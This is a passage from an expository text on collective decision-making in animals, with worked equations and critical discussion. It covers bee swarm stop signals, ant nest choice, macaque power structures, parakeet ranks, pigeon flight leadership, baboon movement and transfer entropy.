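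The four terms are independent discovery at rate γ, spontaneous abandonment at rate α, recruitment by dancing at rate ρ, and stop signals at rate σ. Recruitment depends on the product of a and u because it needs both a dancer and an uncommitted scout. Stop signals depend on the product of a and b because they need a scout from each side.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(a − b)/dt = (ρu − α)(a − b)

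A small lead for either site grows if ρu is greater than α and shrinks if it is smaller. The stop signals cancel out because each side loses bees to them at the same rate. They still affect the outcome through u, because a bee that stops dancing can be recruited again, and the site with more dancers recruits more of these bees.

In a deadlock, a and b have the same constant value x. Setting da/dt to zero gives

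ρu − α = σx − γu/x

Without stop signals, the right-hand side is −γu/x, which is always negative if scouts discover sites independently. Any small lead therefore dies away and the swarm remains split. With stop signals, the deadlock breaks when σx² is greater than γu, which means that each site loses more scouts to stop signals than it gains through independent discovery. In terms of the rates alone, this happens when ρ is greater than α and

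σ > 4αγρ/(ρ − α)²

With α = 1, ρ = 3 and γ = 0.1 per hour, the critical value of σ is 0.3. Without stop signals (σ = 0), the model settles with about 35% of scouts committed to each site. With σ = 3, it settles with about 65% committed to one site and 2% to the other.

Seeley and colleagues found the same behaviour in equations derived from the bees' observed rules. Below a critical rate of stop signalling, the modelled swarm stayed deadlocked. Above it, the swarm chose one of the equal sites at random, or the better site if the sites differed enough. Stop signals aimed at both sides alike did not break the deadlock. In the model above, such signals would make the loss from a equal to σa(a + b), and a lead in a deadlock would again shrink at the rate γu/x. These equations all describe the average behaviour of large swarms. In a real swarm, chance may also break a tie, though perhaps slowly.

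Inhibition is not the only solution. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2025), in *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions*, modelled groups in which members never inhibit one another, but two supporters of an option can jointly recruit an uncommitted member. For two equal options, with x₁ and x₂ the fractions committed to each and x₀ the uncommitted fraction, their equation is

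dxᵢ/dt = πx₀ − xᵢ + (λ₁xᵢ + λ₂xᵢ²)x₀

Here π is the rate of independent adoption, λ₁ the strength of recruitment by single supporters and λ₂ the strength of recruitment by pairs, all relative to the rate of abandonment. The squared term gives the larger side a disproportionate advantage. If λ₂ = 0 and π is above zero, a tie is stable no matter how strong recruitment is. With π = 0.05, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 4, about 73% of the group settles on one option and 2% on the other.

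In this model, independent adoption hinders full consensus because it keeps adding supporters to the losing option, but the group needs it to bring in outside information. March-Pons and colleagues note that strongly nonlinear signalling, or signalling that changes during the decision, can reduce this problem. An ant quorum is nonlinear because an ant recruits much faster once the population has crossed the threshold. The model shows that group recruitment could replace stop signals, but it is not evidence that bees or ants respond to pairs of recruiters.

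### The comparison with brains

Neuroscientists use similar equations to describe how a brain chooses between two options. In the model that Marius Usher and James McClelland published in 2001, two populations of neurons accumulate evidence, gradually lose it and inhibit each other. In simplified form, with activities y₁ and y₂ and incoming evidence I₁ and I₂,

dy₁/dt = I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂ + noise

dy₂/dt = I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁ + noise

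The brain chooses the option whose population of neurons first reaches a threshold. In a swarm, the scouts committed to a site correspond to active neurons, abandonment to the leak k, stop signals to the inhibition w, and the quorum to the threshold.

The appeal of the neural model comes from what happens to the difference between the two populations:

d(y₁ − y₂)/dt = (I₁ − I₂) − (k − w)(y₁ − y₂) + noise

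When the leak and the inhibition are equal, the middle term disappears and the difference is a running total of the evidence. If a steady stream of independent evidence is used to choose between two hypotheses, deciding when this total reaches a fixed bound gives the shortest average decision time for any given error rate.

That proof does not apply directly to the bees. In the neural equations, the inhibition of one population depends only on the other's activity. In the swarm, it depends on the activity of both populations, and its direct effect cancels out of the difference between them. So a swarm and a brain can both use cross-inhibition without both making statistically optimal decisions.

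Decision times in ants also complicate the comparison. A decision-maker that waits for the difference in evidence to build up should take longer to choose between similar options than between dissimilar ones. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier findings that when nests are similar, single ants take longer to choose but colonies take less time. One possible reason is that a colony with two good nests can finish as soon as either reaches a quorum.

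The colony may therefore resemble a different kind of individual decision-maker, such as a starling. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) make this comparison in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. Starlings seem to choose between feeding options using mechanisms that evolved to handle one opportunity at a time, without a separate comparison process.

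### Colonies against single ants

In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested whether ant colonies choose nests better than single ants do. They offered single ants and whole colonies either two nests or eight, half of them poor. According to Science News' *Ants' hive mind*, single ants offered eight nests chose a good one 50% of the time, no better than chance. Colonies did better with eight nests. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, so no ant had to keep track of all eight.

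Whether a colony chooses better than a single ant depends on how difficult the choice is. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) offered ants a dark nest and a second nest whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies were more likely than single ants to choose the darker nest when the two were almost equally dark, but single ants did better when the difference was large. Yong reports that on the easiest task, single ants chose correctly 90% of the time and colonies 80%.

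The voting model cannot explain this reversal. If each scout in a colony voted correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the colony would be right 99% of the time even with a threshold of three votes. But a lone ant tends to visit both nests and compare them, whereas many scouts in a colony see only one, so their votes are probably less accurate than a lone ant's choice. Their votes also aren't independent, because early supporters recruit later ones. This positive feedback amplifies small differences between similar nests, but if many ants happen to find the bright nest first, they can reach a quorum there before others have built up support for the dark one.

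Testing an ant alone therefore removes its nestmates and also changes its task. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik add that workers rarely make such decisions alone and did not evolve to do so. These tests are good evidence that a colony's strengths and weaknesses differ from a lone ant's, but they do not isolate the effect of interaction between ants.

Biologists also disagree about how much individual ants compare nests. Science News' *Ants do real estate the simple way* reports that Robinson and colleagues fitted ants in nine colonies with radio tags and gave each colony a choice of two nests. Scouts that visited both did not appear to favor the darker one when recruiting. Another researcher, who had found evidence of comparison in the same species using different tests, said that "the jury is still out". *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* accepts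 that ants can compare nests, but points out that a model in which each ant simply accepts or rejects a nest reproduces the colonies' choices. Comparison is therefore not needed to explain those choices, though ants may still compare nests when making them.

### Do colonies decide optimally?

A claim that colonies decide optimally needs a loss function, a rule that gives each outcome a cost. For house-hunting, a reasonable one is

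expected loss = E[q_best − q_chosen] + cE[T] + sP(split)

The first term is the average loss from living in a nest of quality q_chosen when one of quality q_best was available. The second is the average time T the move takes, multiplied by the loss c per hour. The third is the chance that the colony splits, multiplied by the loss s from splitting.

Different claims of optimality use different parts of this formula. The proof for the neural model treats every error as equally bad and leaves out splitting, so Marshall and Reina's objection to judging colonies by accuracy alone applies to it. Under the full formula, stop signals can be valuable even when a swarm is choosing between two identical boxes. They can't improve accuracy in that case, but they save time and keep the swarm together.

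*Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that ant colonies converge on the best nest and are mathematically equivalent to random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many varied decision trees. The argument assumes that each ant keeps a probability distribution over the quality of every site, draws a random value from each distribution and picks the site with the highest value. It proves convergence only as time goes to infinity, so it ignores the disadvantages of deciding slowly. Real colonies stop at a quorum, and in Sasaki's easiest test they chose the brighter, worse nest a fifth of the time. The theorem may be correct for ants that fit its assumptions, but it is not evidence that real colonies are optimal.

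Other experiments test whether choices are consistent, which is a weaker requirement because a consistent colony could still choose badly or take too long. In one, described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 ant colonies split about equally between two nests. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest that resembled one of the two but was worse. The decoy did not shift the colonies' preference, but isolated ants given a similar choice did change theirs.

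Even this consistency may not hold everywhere. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) showed in a model that the feedback strength that gives a group the best chance of choosing the best option depends on how many options there are. A group whose feedback is well suited to two options may therefore change its preferences when a third appears. The paper describes positive feedback as a rule of thumb that is often fast and accurate but will look irrational under some experimental conditions.

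The experiments support the claim that colonies adjust speed and accuracy in a sensible direction. They do not show whether colonies strike the best balance, because they measure which nest a colony chooses and how quickly, not how well it later survives and reproduces. To test for an optimum, researchers would have to measure how much an extra hour in the open harms a colony and how much worse it fares in the second-best nest, then find out whether any other quorum would have given a lower total loss.

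## How fights among macaques become a power structure

For as long as they live together, pigtailed macaques, monkeys from Southeast Asia, keep working out which of them can win fights, whereas a house-hunting colony settles on one answer and moves in. The macaques learn by fighting, signal their conclusions to one another, and seem to use the result when the next fight breaks out. Flack and her colleagues have studied all of these steps in one captive group.

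### Fights, signals and power

The group lived at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia, in an outdoor compound of about 38 by 20 metres with attached indoor quarters. It had 84 members, 48 of them socially mature: four adult males, 25 adult females and 19 subadults. Between June and October 1998, Flack watched the monkeys for up to eight hours a day, about 156 hours in all. She scanned the compound from left to right and recorded every fight she saw, with its start, its end and the part each monkey played. A fight can involve many monkeys, but they usually join one after another, so an observer can follow the sequence. She treated a fight as over after two minutes without aggression or withdrawal.

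Fights are the fastest-changing part of the system. Size, experience and allies decide which monkey usually wins, but tiredness or a friend who happens to be nearby can reverse the result of a single fight. Among the 761 pairs that fought, the outcome changed from one fight to the next 292 times.

Flack also recorded the silent bared-teeth display, in which a monkey draws back its lips and the corners of its mouth. During a fight, the display means that the monkey is about to give way. A monkey may also give it outside a fight, for example when another walks past, to signal that it accepts a subordinate role for some time to come. Because the two aren't in conflict at that moment, the receiver is less likely to take the signal as being about a current fight. Of the 704 pairs that exchanged this peaceful signal during the study, only two reversed its direction. Fight outcomes changed more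 than a hundred times as often per pair.

The signals change slowly because a monkey gives them only after a history of losing. Suppose that the stronger of two monkeys wins 70% of their fights, each independent of the last. Anyone who judged by one fight would pick the wrong monkey 30% of the time. Now suppose that a monkey signals once it has lost k more fights to its opponent than it has won. The chance that the stronger monkey is the one to signal is

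0.3ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ)

For k = 3 this is about 7%, after 6.4 fights on average. For k = 5 it is 1.4%, after about 12 fights. These numbers are invented, but they show how one signal can summarize a series of unreliable results fairly reliably. In the real group, Flack found that a single signal predicted later fights better than any single earlier fight did.

The contrast in speed is probably somewhat exaggerated. Flack analysed a period she had defined as stable because no signal reversal changed any monkey's power, so the choice of period partly explains the low rate of reversals.

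In this work, power means how much the group agrees that a monkey can use force successfully. It should change even more slowly, since it depends on signals from many other monkeys, but four months of data were too short to measure how slowly. Flack argues that power can't change too slowly either, because fighting ability changes and an outdated consensus would be misleading.

A few monkeys had far more power than the rest. They could step in and stop other monkeys' fights at little risk to themselves, which is called policing. When an experiment prevented them from intervening, the group's social networks became less stable. Pairs that exchange the signals in peaceful settings also fight less and groom more, and Flack's analyses suggest that the signal causes this. They still fight sometimes, which gives a subordinate that has grown stronger a chance to reverse the relationship.

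### Putting a number on consensus

A measure of a monkey's power should reflect both how many signals it receives and how widely they are spread across senders, because ten signals from one timid neighbour are little evidence of what the group thinks. Entropy measures this spread when each probability is one sender's share of the signals. Ten signals from one sender give an entropy of 0 bits, while one signal from each of ten senders gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A hundred signals spread evenly over the same ten senders also give 3.32 bits, so Flack and Krakauer multiplied the entropy by the number of signals. The resulting score, called Shannon Consensus after the founder of information theory, is 33 for the ten signals from ten senders and 332 for the hundred.

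Multiplying the number of signals by the number of senders is simpler than calculating Shannon Consensus and often gives a similar ranking. The two scores differ when one sender dominates. Suppose a monkey receives 91 signals from one companion and one from each of nine others. The simpler score is 100 × 10 = 1,000, the same as if each companion had sent ten signals. Shannon Consensus is about 72, compared with 332 if each had sent ten.

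Flack's group later compared seven such algorithms. They used each one to score every monkey from the peaceful signals, then checked the scores against behaviour they had recorded separately during roughly a thousand fights. A powerful monkey should receive more requests for help from fighters. When it intervenes, it should need less aggression and receive less in return.

| Algorithm | A monkey scores highly if | How well it predicted behaviour |
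|---|---|---|
| Weighted Simple Consensus | It receives many signals and has many senders | Best |
| Shannon Consensus | It receives many signals, evenly spread over many senders | Close behind |
| Eigenvector Centrality | Its senders themselves score highly | Close behind |
| Graph Laplacian | It has many, evenly spread signals, and its senders do not | In between |
| Simple Consensus | It has many senders | Among the weakest |
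| Borda count | Many senders signal to it more than to others | Among the weakest |
| David's Score | It receives signals from monkeys that receive many, and sends few | Among the weakest |

All seven scores correlated with the behaviour, and the top three were too close to rank on prediction alone. They were also much better at predicting the behaviour of the most powerful monkeys than of the rest. Eigenvector Centrality had a slight advantage in the comparison because it has an extra parameter, which the researchers set to the value that predicted best. It needs this parameter because one monkey signalled to nobody and would otherwise accumulate all the score.

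The ranking of the algorithms does not carry over to every network. In a network of physicists linked by joint papers, only Eigenvector Centrality predicted who won more grant money, perhaps because reviewers may not judge proposals from their own collaborators but may judge those from their collaborators' collaborators. In a network of yeast genes, all seven scores identified the genes yeast needs to survive, and Eigenvector Centrality again did best, by a small margin.

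The best score needs only two rough counts, and a monkey could plausibly keep track of both: how many others signal to it and how often. The data suggest that monkeys know something about their own power and that of others, but they don't show which calculation a monkey performs, because several algorithms would produce much the same behavior.

### Inferring rules from who joins which fight

Power builds up over months, but each fight also has a short-term history. *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack, 2010) starts from the record of 1,096 fights and looks for decision rules that would reproduce it, using only the names of the mature monkeys in each fight. Ordinary game theory instead starts from the payoffs of fighting and works out which strategies should do well.

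They began by asking whether monkey A's presence in one fight makes monkey B more likely to appear in the next:

ΔP(A → B) = [N(B|A) − N_null(B|A)] / N(A)

N(A) is the number of fights that involved A, and N(B|A) is the number of times that B appeared in the fight that followed. N_null(B|A) is the average of that count over shuffled records, as in the later spider monkey study. Here the shuffling changes the order of the fights but keeps the same monkeys in each. If A took part in 100 fights, B appeared in the next one 15 times, and the shuffled average is 9, then ΔP is 0.06, which would be among the stronger links in the real data. The same formula works for pairs, such as how A and B having fought together affects whether C joins the next fight. The real record contained significantly more positive links than the shuffled ones.

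The researchers then treated each ΔP as a probability of joining or avoiding the next fight and built simulated groups that followed different rules. A monkey might respond to single fighters or to pairs, or two monkeys might jointly respond to a single fighter. Each rule also needs a way to combine conflicting influences. After a fight among A, B and C, the involvement of A and B might make monkey D more likely to join the next fight, while that of B and C makes D less likely to. A cautious monkey joins only if every relevant pair favours joining (AND), while a quarrelsome one needs just one (OR). Each simulated series of fights started with a random pair and ended when the rules brought fewer than two monkeys into the next fight.

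| Rule | Cautious (AND) | Quarrelsome (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| One monkey responds to one fighter | Fights stay very small | Fights rarely grow much beyond three |
| One monkey responds to a pair | Fight sizes match the real ones | Fights engulf the group |
| Two monkeys respond to one fighter | Fights engulf the group | Fights engulf the group |

Only the cautious response to pairs reproduced the real distribution of fight sizes, though it produced slightly too few fights with ten or more participants. DeDeo and colleagues concluded that these monkeys decide whether to fight based on who fought with whom, and that no single troublemaker explains the large fights. Large fights also harmed the group as a whole, since the average member received more bites and other physical aggression in them, and more attacks that fighters redirected at bystanders.

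The winning model has many parameters, however. It needs a number for each of the 48 monkeys' responses to each of the 1,128 possible pairs, about 54,000 in all, estimated from 1,096 fights. The researchers did not tune these numbers to fit the fight sizes, and the model still ranked first under a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. DeDeo and colleagues also tested the model by randomly reassigning the responses among monkeys and pairs. The original model's predictions correlated with the data at between 0.37 and 0.80 on five measures, such as how often each monkey fought. With fully shuffled responses, the correlations fell to between about −0.03 and 0.20. It therefore matters which monkey responds to which pair, but the exact strength of each response matters less. The results were nearly as good when each response could take only five values, from "strongly avoid" to "strongly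 join".

Fight sizes are weaker evidence than these correlations. Lee and colleagues found that many different sets of responses to pairs produce the same distribution of sizes, so a model can match that distribution and still be wrong about who responds to whom. The model also fitted the most and least powerful monkeys worst. The poor fit for the powerful ones makes sense, since a monkey that polices fights probably has its own reasons for joining them.

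The monkeys also may not be responding to earlier fights at all. Something that lasts for a while, such as a delivery of food, could bring the same animals into two fights in a row without the first fight influencing the second. Shuffling the order of fights removes these effects along with real responses, so comparing the real and shuffled sequences can't separate the two. DeDeo and colleagues looked for links between fights two steps apart and found none strong enough to detect, which counts against causes that last across several fights. Ruling out shorter-lived causes would require preventing a fight and observing who then stays out of the next one.

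### Shorter descriptions and a critical point

No monkey is likely to carry 54,000 probabilities in its head. Lee and colleagues looked for a simpler description with sparse coding, a technique from neuroscience that Daniels, Krakauer and Flack had applied to these fights in 2012. Write each fight as a list x of zeros and ones that records who took part. Sparse coding looks for a small set of recurring groups g₁, g₂ and so on, and describes each fight with as few of them as possible. In its standard form, it minimises

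|x − Σ aₖgₖ|² + λ Σ |aₖ|

The first term measures how much of the fight the groups fail to describe. The second term penalises using many groups, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If the same three relatives repeatedly appear in fights together, they become one group, so a fight between them and an outsider takes two entries instead of the four needed to list each animal.

Lee and colleagues found about 12 such groups, each with between one and five monkeys. A circuit in which these groups influence one another and individual monkeys has at most around 700 links and still fitted the data reasonably well. It again contained more responses to pairs, and fewer to single fighters, than shuffled data would give. A monkey could more plausibly remember a dozen regular groups, but the analysis does not show that any monkey does. The circuit compresses the record for the researcher, and in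 Flack's terms it is a coarse-graining from outside until someone shows that the monkeys act on it.

The length of fights also suggests that pairs within a fight influence one another. *Collective memory in primate conflict implied by temporal scaling collapse* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2017) reports that the duration of a fight follows the number of possible pairs among its participants, which rises from 3 for three monkeys to 45 for ten. Interactions within a fight also stay correlated for longer than nearly all fights last. The researchers call this collective memory, because what one pair does depends on what others did earlier in the fight.

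How far a fight spreads depends on how readily each fighter draws in others. Suppose each fighter in a very large group draws in R others on average. A fight that starts with two monkeys then grows to an average of 2/(1 − R) monkeys. If R is 0.5, the average is four, and raising R by 0.02 hardly changes it. If R is 0.9, the average is 20, and the same increase brings it to 25. The average grows without limit as R approaches 1, the critical point of this model.

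In *Control of critical behavior in a small-scale social system*, Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2016) place the macaque group near a critical point and examine how its members' behaviour could move it closer or further away. They suggest that systems near a critical point may be more adaptive, because a small change in members' behaviour can change the whole group. The same sensitivity would also make the group easier to disrupt. Being near the critical point is not obviously an advantage for the macaques, because their large fights injure bystanders.

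A group of 48 has no sharp boundary between small fights and unlimited ones, so "near" has to mean near the point where the group's response would be greatest. That point comes from a model fitted to the fights, and another model might put it elsewhere. The choice of monkeys also matters. The journal version, *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, leaves out the 36 immature monkeys because their behaviour was still developing, so it would underestimate the size of any fight that spread through them.

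### When reluctance to submit helps the group

Each monkey would rather be dominant than subordinate, which gives it a reason not to be impartial. *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (Brush, Krakauer and Flack, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which this self-interest improves the consensus rather than distorting it.

In the accumulation phase of the model, pairs fight and each monkey gathers evidence about which of them is stronger. The researchers adapted the leaky integrator, a neural model of the kind already compared with honeybee swarms. In simplified form, for the weaker monkey of a pair,

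dx/dt = s − kx + noise

Here x is a monkey's accumulated evidence that it is the weaker of the pair, s is the average rate at which fights supply this evidence, and k is the rate at which the monkey forgets it. The monkey submits when x is high enough. Unlike a neuron, each monkey also has preferences about the outcome and loses out by delaying the decision, so the researchers had to model the pair as players in a game. In the aggregation phase, an algorithm like those in the table above combines all the pairs' decisions into a power structure. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between this structure and the monkeys' true fighting abilities.

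Conflicts of interest could raise this mutual information and leave every monkey better off, probably because a monkey that hates to submit waits for stronger evidence. In the earlier example, waiting for a lead of three defeats instead of one cut the rate of mistaken signals from 30% to 7%. In theory, conflicting goals can also help groups that share decisions by making their members' errors less correlated.

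If monkeys are too reluctant to submit, many pairs will never settle their relationship. In the equation above, x tends to stay near s/k, where forgetting cancels new evidence. If s is 0.4 and k is 0.1, that level is 4, so a monkey that submits only when x reaches 8 will hardly ever submit. The disadvantage of waiting counteracts this reluctance, and changing the size of that disadvantage in the model produced different power structures. The Santa Fe Institute's *How living systems compute solutions to problems* (2018) describes this as a way for a group to adjust how many members become disproportionately powerful. Earlier work had suggested that three or four is a beneficial number.

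The model takes the two phases from observations of the real group, but its main result comes from calculation. Nobody made the real monkeys more or less stubborn, and their true fighting abilities are unknown. Powerful monkeys in the compound were usually the best fighters, but fighting ability was judged largely by who won. Winning depends partly on allies, and fighters ask powerful monkeys for help more often. If alliances also form more easily around powerful monkeys, power may create some of the ability it is supposed to reflect. An error is clearly defined in the model because the true abilities are fixed in advance, but defining one in the real group would require a measure of ability that doesn't depend on a monkey's social position.

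### Beyond one compound

The measurements of signals, joining rules, factions and criticality all come from the same group over the same few months, so they do not confirm one another as separate experiments would. Life in the compound was also unusual, because keepers fed the monkeys before observations and once during them, which probably reduced fights over food, and a loser could not leave the group. DeDeo and colleagues concluded that memory of past fights explains conflict better than immediate competition for resources. They expect memory to matter in the wild too, though ecological pressures might obscure its effect.

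Policing may be even less general. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, which studies rhesus macaques, cautions that policing may stabilise only societies in which power is as unequal as it was at Yerkes. Studying a second species would not settle how general policing is, because two groups of the same species may behave differently. Hobson (2018) argues that how animals use social information in aggression should not be treated as a fixed trait of a species.

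The best comparison so far comes from monk parakeets. In *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, Hobson and DeDeo (2015) released two groups, of 21 and 19 birds, into a large outdoor pen and watched each for 24 days. Few of the birds had lived together in the preceding months, so the researchers could see a hierarchy form, which the macaque data could not show. They counted a victory when one bird approached another and drove it off its perch, and recorded 1,013 clear victories in one group and 1,360 in the other.

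Any set of attacks yields some ranking, even if the birds know nothing about rank. Hobson and DeDeo therefore compared the real attacks with random ones that produced the same power scores. Many different attack networks can produce the same scores, because a network for a group of 21 has 420 numbers, one for each possible attacker and target, and the scores fix only 20.

In the first six days, the birds' choice of targets looked no different from the random version. After about a week, they concentrated their attacks on birds just below them in rank. Over the last 18 days, attacks on birds one to five ranks below were 2.1 times as frequent as expected in one group and 1.51 times in the other. Body size did not predict rank, and proximity in the pen predicted it weakly at best, so the birds probably relied on what they had learned from fights.

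The birds may have learned their ranks partly by watching others. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks D, then D is probably far below A. In the random networks, A would attack D more than average, whereas the real birds attacked such distant targets less. But by the end, about nine in ten of the possible links in each attack network were present, so many birds could have learned from their own encounters which opponents ranked far below them. Hobson and DeDeo left one bird out of the second group's main analysis because the others mostly attacked her in response to unwanted approaches.

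The parakeet study supports the general claim that members of a group can act on an aggregate that their own behaviour created. It describes nothing like the macaques' bared-teeth signal, so the birds had to judge from the attacks themselves. A simple count of signals and signallers did best among the macaques, but the equivalent count of attacks and attackers missed much of the pattern in the parakeets' choice of targets.

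*Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* reports that wild spider monkeys, which can walk away from one another, draw on several companions when they decide whether to stay or go. This makes it more plausible that influence from several companions at once is common among monkeys and not a product of captivity. The study cannot show whether power forms in the same way as it does among macaques, because it recorded which monkeys were present, not which ones fought or signalled submission.

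## Who leads? Pigeons, baboons and fish

A macaque with the power to stop other monkeys' fights safely does not necessarily lead the group when it walks off. In a moving group, "leading" can mean being in front, moving first, being followed (others move because this animal did) or having information that the others lack, such as the way to food. These often go together, but not always. On a guided walk, for example, a child might run ahead and pick a path at every fork, while the guide walks at the back and calls out when the path is wrong. The child is in front and moves first, but the guide has the information and decides where the party goes.

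Researchers have to infer influence, mostly from timing, because GPS and video tracks show where each animal was and when it moved, but not whether it moved because of another animal.

### Pigeons that turn a fraction of a second sooner

Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with GPS loggers that recorded their positions five times a second. They tracked 11 free flights around the loft and four flights home from about 14 km away, mostly in flocks of nine or ten. For each pair of birds i and j, they calculated

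C(τ) = ⟨vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ)⟩

vᵢ(t) is an arrow of length 1 in bird i's direction of flight at time t. The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, and the angle brackets mean an average over the flight. C(τ) therefore measures how closely j's direction matches i's direction τ seconds earlier. The τ that gives the best match is the pair's directional correlation delay. If this delay is positive, j turns after i, and the researchers count i as the leader of the pair.

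Suppose both birds circle at 10° per second and j lags 0.4 seconds behind i. C(τ) reaches its maximum of 1 at τ = 0.4 seconds. At τ = 0 it is 0.998, so the peak is shallow and researchers need many data points to find it. If both birds fly in a straight line, C(τ) is the same for every τ, so it has no peak.

Nagy and colleagues found a clear direction in 63% of pairs, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. In 12 of the 15 flights, these pairs formed a hierarchy with no loops such as A leading B, B leading C and C leading A. That seems striking, because a flock of ten with 63% of its pairs linked would contain seven or eight three-bird loops on average if the directions were random.

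Random directions are a weak comparison, however, because birds that turn in a regular order, whatever the cause, will have delays that form a hierarchy with few loops. For example, if B turns 0.2 seconds after A, and C turns 0.3 seconds after B, then C turns 0.5 seconds after A. The order also partly carried over between types of flight, which is better evidence that it reflects something lasting about the birds. Their average delays on free flights had a correlation of 0.80 with their average delays on flights home.

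The birds' positions may be what carried over. Pigeons that flew near the front tended to rank high in the hierarchy (a correlation of 0.86). If two birds independently followed the same winding road at 55 km/h, one nearly 6 m behind the other, the rear bird would reach every bend 0.37 seconds later and look like a follower. This explanation is less plausible for the free flights, where the birds had no route to follow.

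It is also unclear whether pigeons follow the best navigators. Nagy and colleagues released each bird once on its own and found only a weak link between its rank and the efficiency of its route. The link became stronger when they left out one bird that had flown very far off course, but it was still not statistically significant.

*Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) reports that the most common delay between two birds was zero, and suggests that a strict hierarchy may not fully explain how flocks behave. A network that includes only the pairs with a clear leader will make a flock look more hierarchical than it is. Results also depend on which moments are counted. *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016) used only those when two birds were within 100 m of each other, which excludes stretches where the flock had scattered.

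Hierarchy may weaken as flocks grow. Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, reanalysed flights by single pigeons and by flocks of two, four and eight. In their simulation, a bird that strays more than 74° from the direction of home turns straight back towards it. Each of its flockmates then does the same with probability

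Pᵢ = e^(−η(i − 1))

where i is the rank of the bird that strayed. If η = 0, all birds have equal influence. If η = 1, the top bird's corrections always spread, the second bird's spread 37% of the time and the third's 14%. Simulated flocks of equals kept closer to the direction of home than real flocks did. To match the real flights, Ghosh and colleagues had to make influence unequal, but less so in larger flocks.

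Shared errors, as well as unequal influence, could explain why real flocks do worse than simulated flocks of equals. The simulated birds strayed independently, but real birds may make the same errors, which would also limit how much a flock gains from its size. Ghosh and colleagues found the same trend when they estimated η from correlation delays. In a flock of two, though, one bird's lead is the other's lag, so the delays give only one number, which isn't enough to determine both η and the time constant they fitted with it.

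### Pulls and anchors in a baboon troop

Correlation delay works best for animals that keep moving together, but baboons stop, start and wander apart. *Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons* (Strandburg-Peshkin et al., 2015) therefore looks for attempts to get others to move. It uses simultaneous GPS tracks of members of a wild troop to examine how the distance between each pair rose and fell.

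Suppose baboon A walks away from baboon B, and the distance between them grows from 5 m to 25 m. If B then catches up, the event is a pull. If B stays put and A comes back, it is an anchor. An algorithm can find both by searching the tracks for a low point in the distance between two animals, followed by a peak and another low point. The animal that moved more before the peak is the initiator. The event is a pull if the other animal moved more after the peak, and an anchor if the initiator did.

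Unlike correlation delay, this method also records failed attempts, which helps to separate moving first from being followed. A baboon that sets off 100 times and is followed 30 times has more pulls than one that sets off 20 times and is followed 15 times, but the second is more likely to be followed when it moves (75% versus 30%).

Baboons were more likely to follow when several initiators agreed on a direction. When initiators went in different directions and the angle between those directions was small, followers went in between. Above a critical angle, they chose one direction, usually the one with more initiators.

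Compromise probably stops being useful at wide angles because it slows progress towards both destinations. An animal that walks midway between two directions separated by an angle θ approaches each destination at cos(θ/2) times its walking speed. That is 94% of full speed at 40° but only 50% at 120°, and at 180° the animal gets no closer to either.

Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues conclude that baboons share decisions about travel even though their society is strongly hierarchical. Dominant animals therefore don't necessarily control where the group goes. *Compromise or choose* reports the same switch from compromise to majority choice in two groups of vulturine guineafowl, a ground-dwelling bird. Every bird could lead the group off, but the others were more likely to follow males than females.

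Both studies infer following from movement, but B may walk after A for reasons that have nothing to do with A. If both baboons want to get round a thicket and A reaches the only gap first, the tracks will show A pulling B. *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure*, a later analysis of the same baboon tracks, acknowledges that the earlier work neglected habitat. The researchers photographed the area with a drone and built a three-dimensional map precise to about 5 cm. They then modelled the baboons' choices, about 5 m of travel at a time, using both the habitat and the positions of other baboons. The model can separate the two influences, but only for the habitat features it includes.

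Familiar routes create a similar problem. *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society*, a study of wild Guinea baboons, notes that some primate groups have habitual routes, so they may have little left to decide once they have picked a direction. A baboon at the back on such a route may know the way as well as the one in front.

The majority rule also ignores who the initiators are. *Individual-level movement bias leads to the formation of higher-order social structure* notes that the rule seems to leave little room for particular relationships, but it also cites a later finding that the locations of a baboon's usual companions best predicted where it would be ten minutes later. Both results could be correct if baboons follow the majority when a movement begins but drift back to their companions as they travel.

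### Transfer entropy

Researchers who study fish often use transfer entropy, which measures whether one animal's past helps to predict another's next move. From X to Y, it is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₙ₊₁, yₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₙ) log₂ [p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₙ) / p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here yₙ₊₁ is Y's next move, yₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of Y's last k moves and xₙ is X's latest move. The sum runs over every combination of the three. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

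T(X→Y) = H(Yₙ₊₁ | Yₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | Yₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₙ)

Suppose that X turns left or right at random at every step and Y copies X's last turn. Y's past turns don't help predict its next one, so the uncertainty given Y's past alone is 1 bit. X's last turn determines Y's next turn, so the uncertainty given both pasts is 0, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from Y to X is 0, because Y's past doesn't help predict X's next turn.

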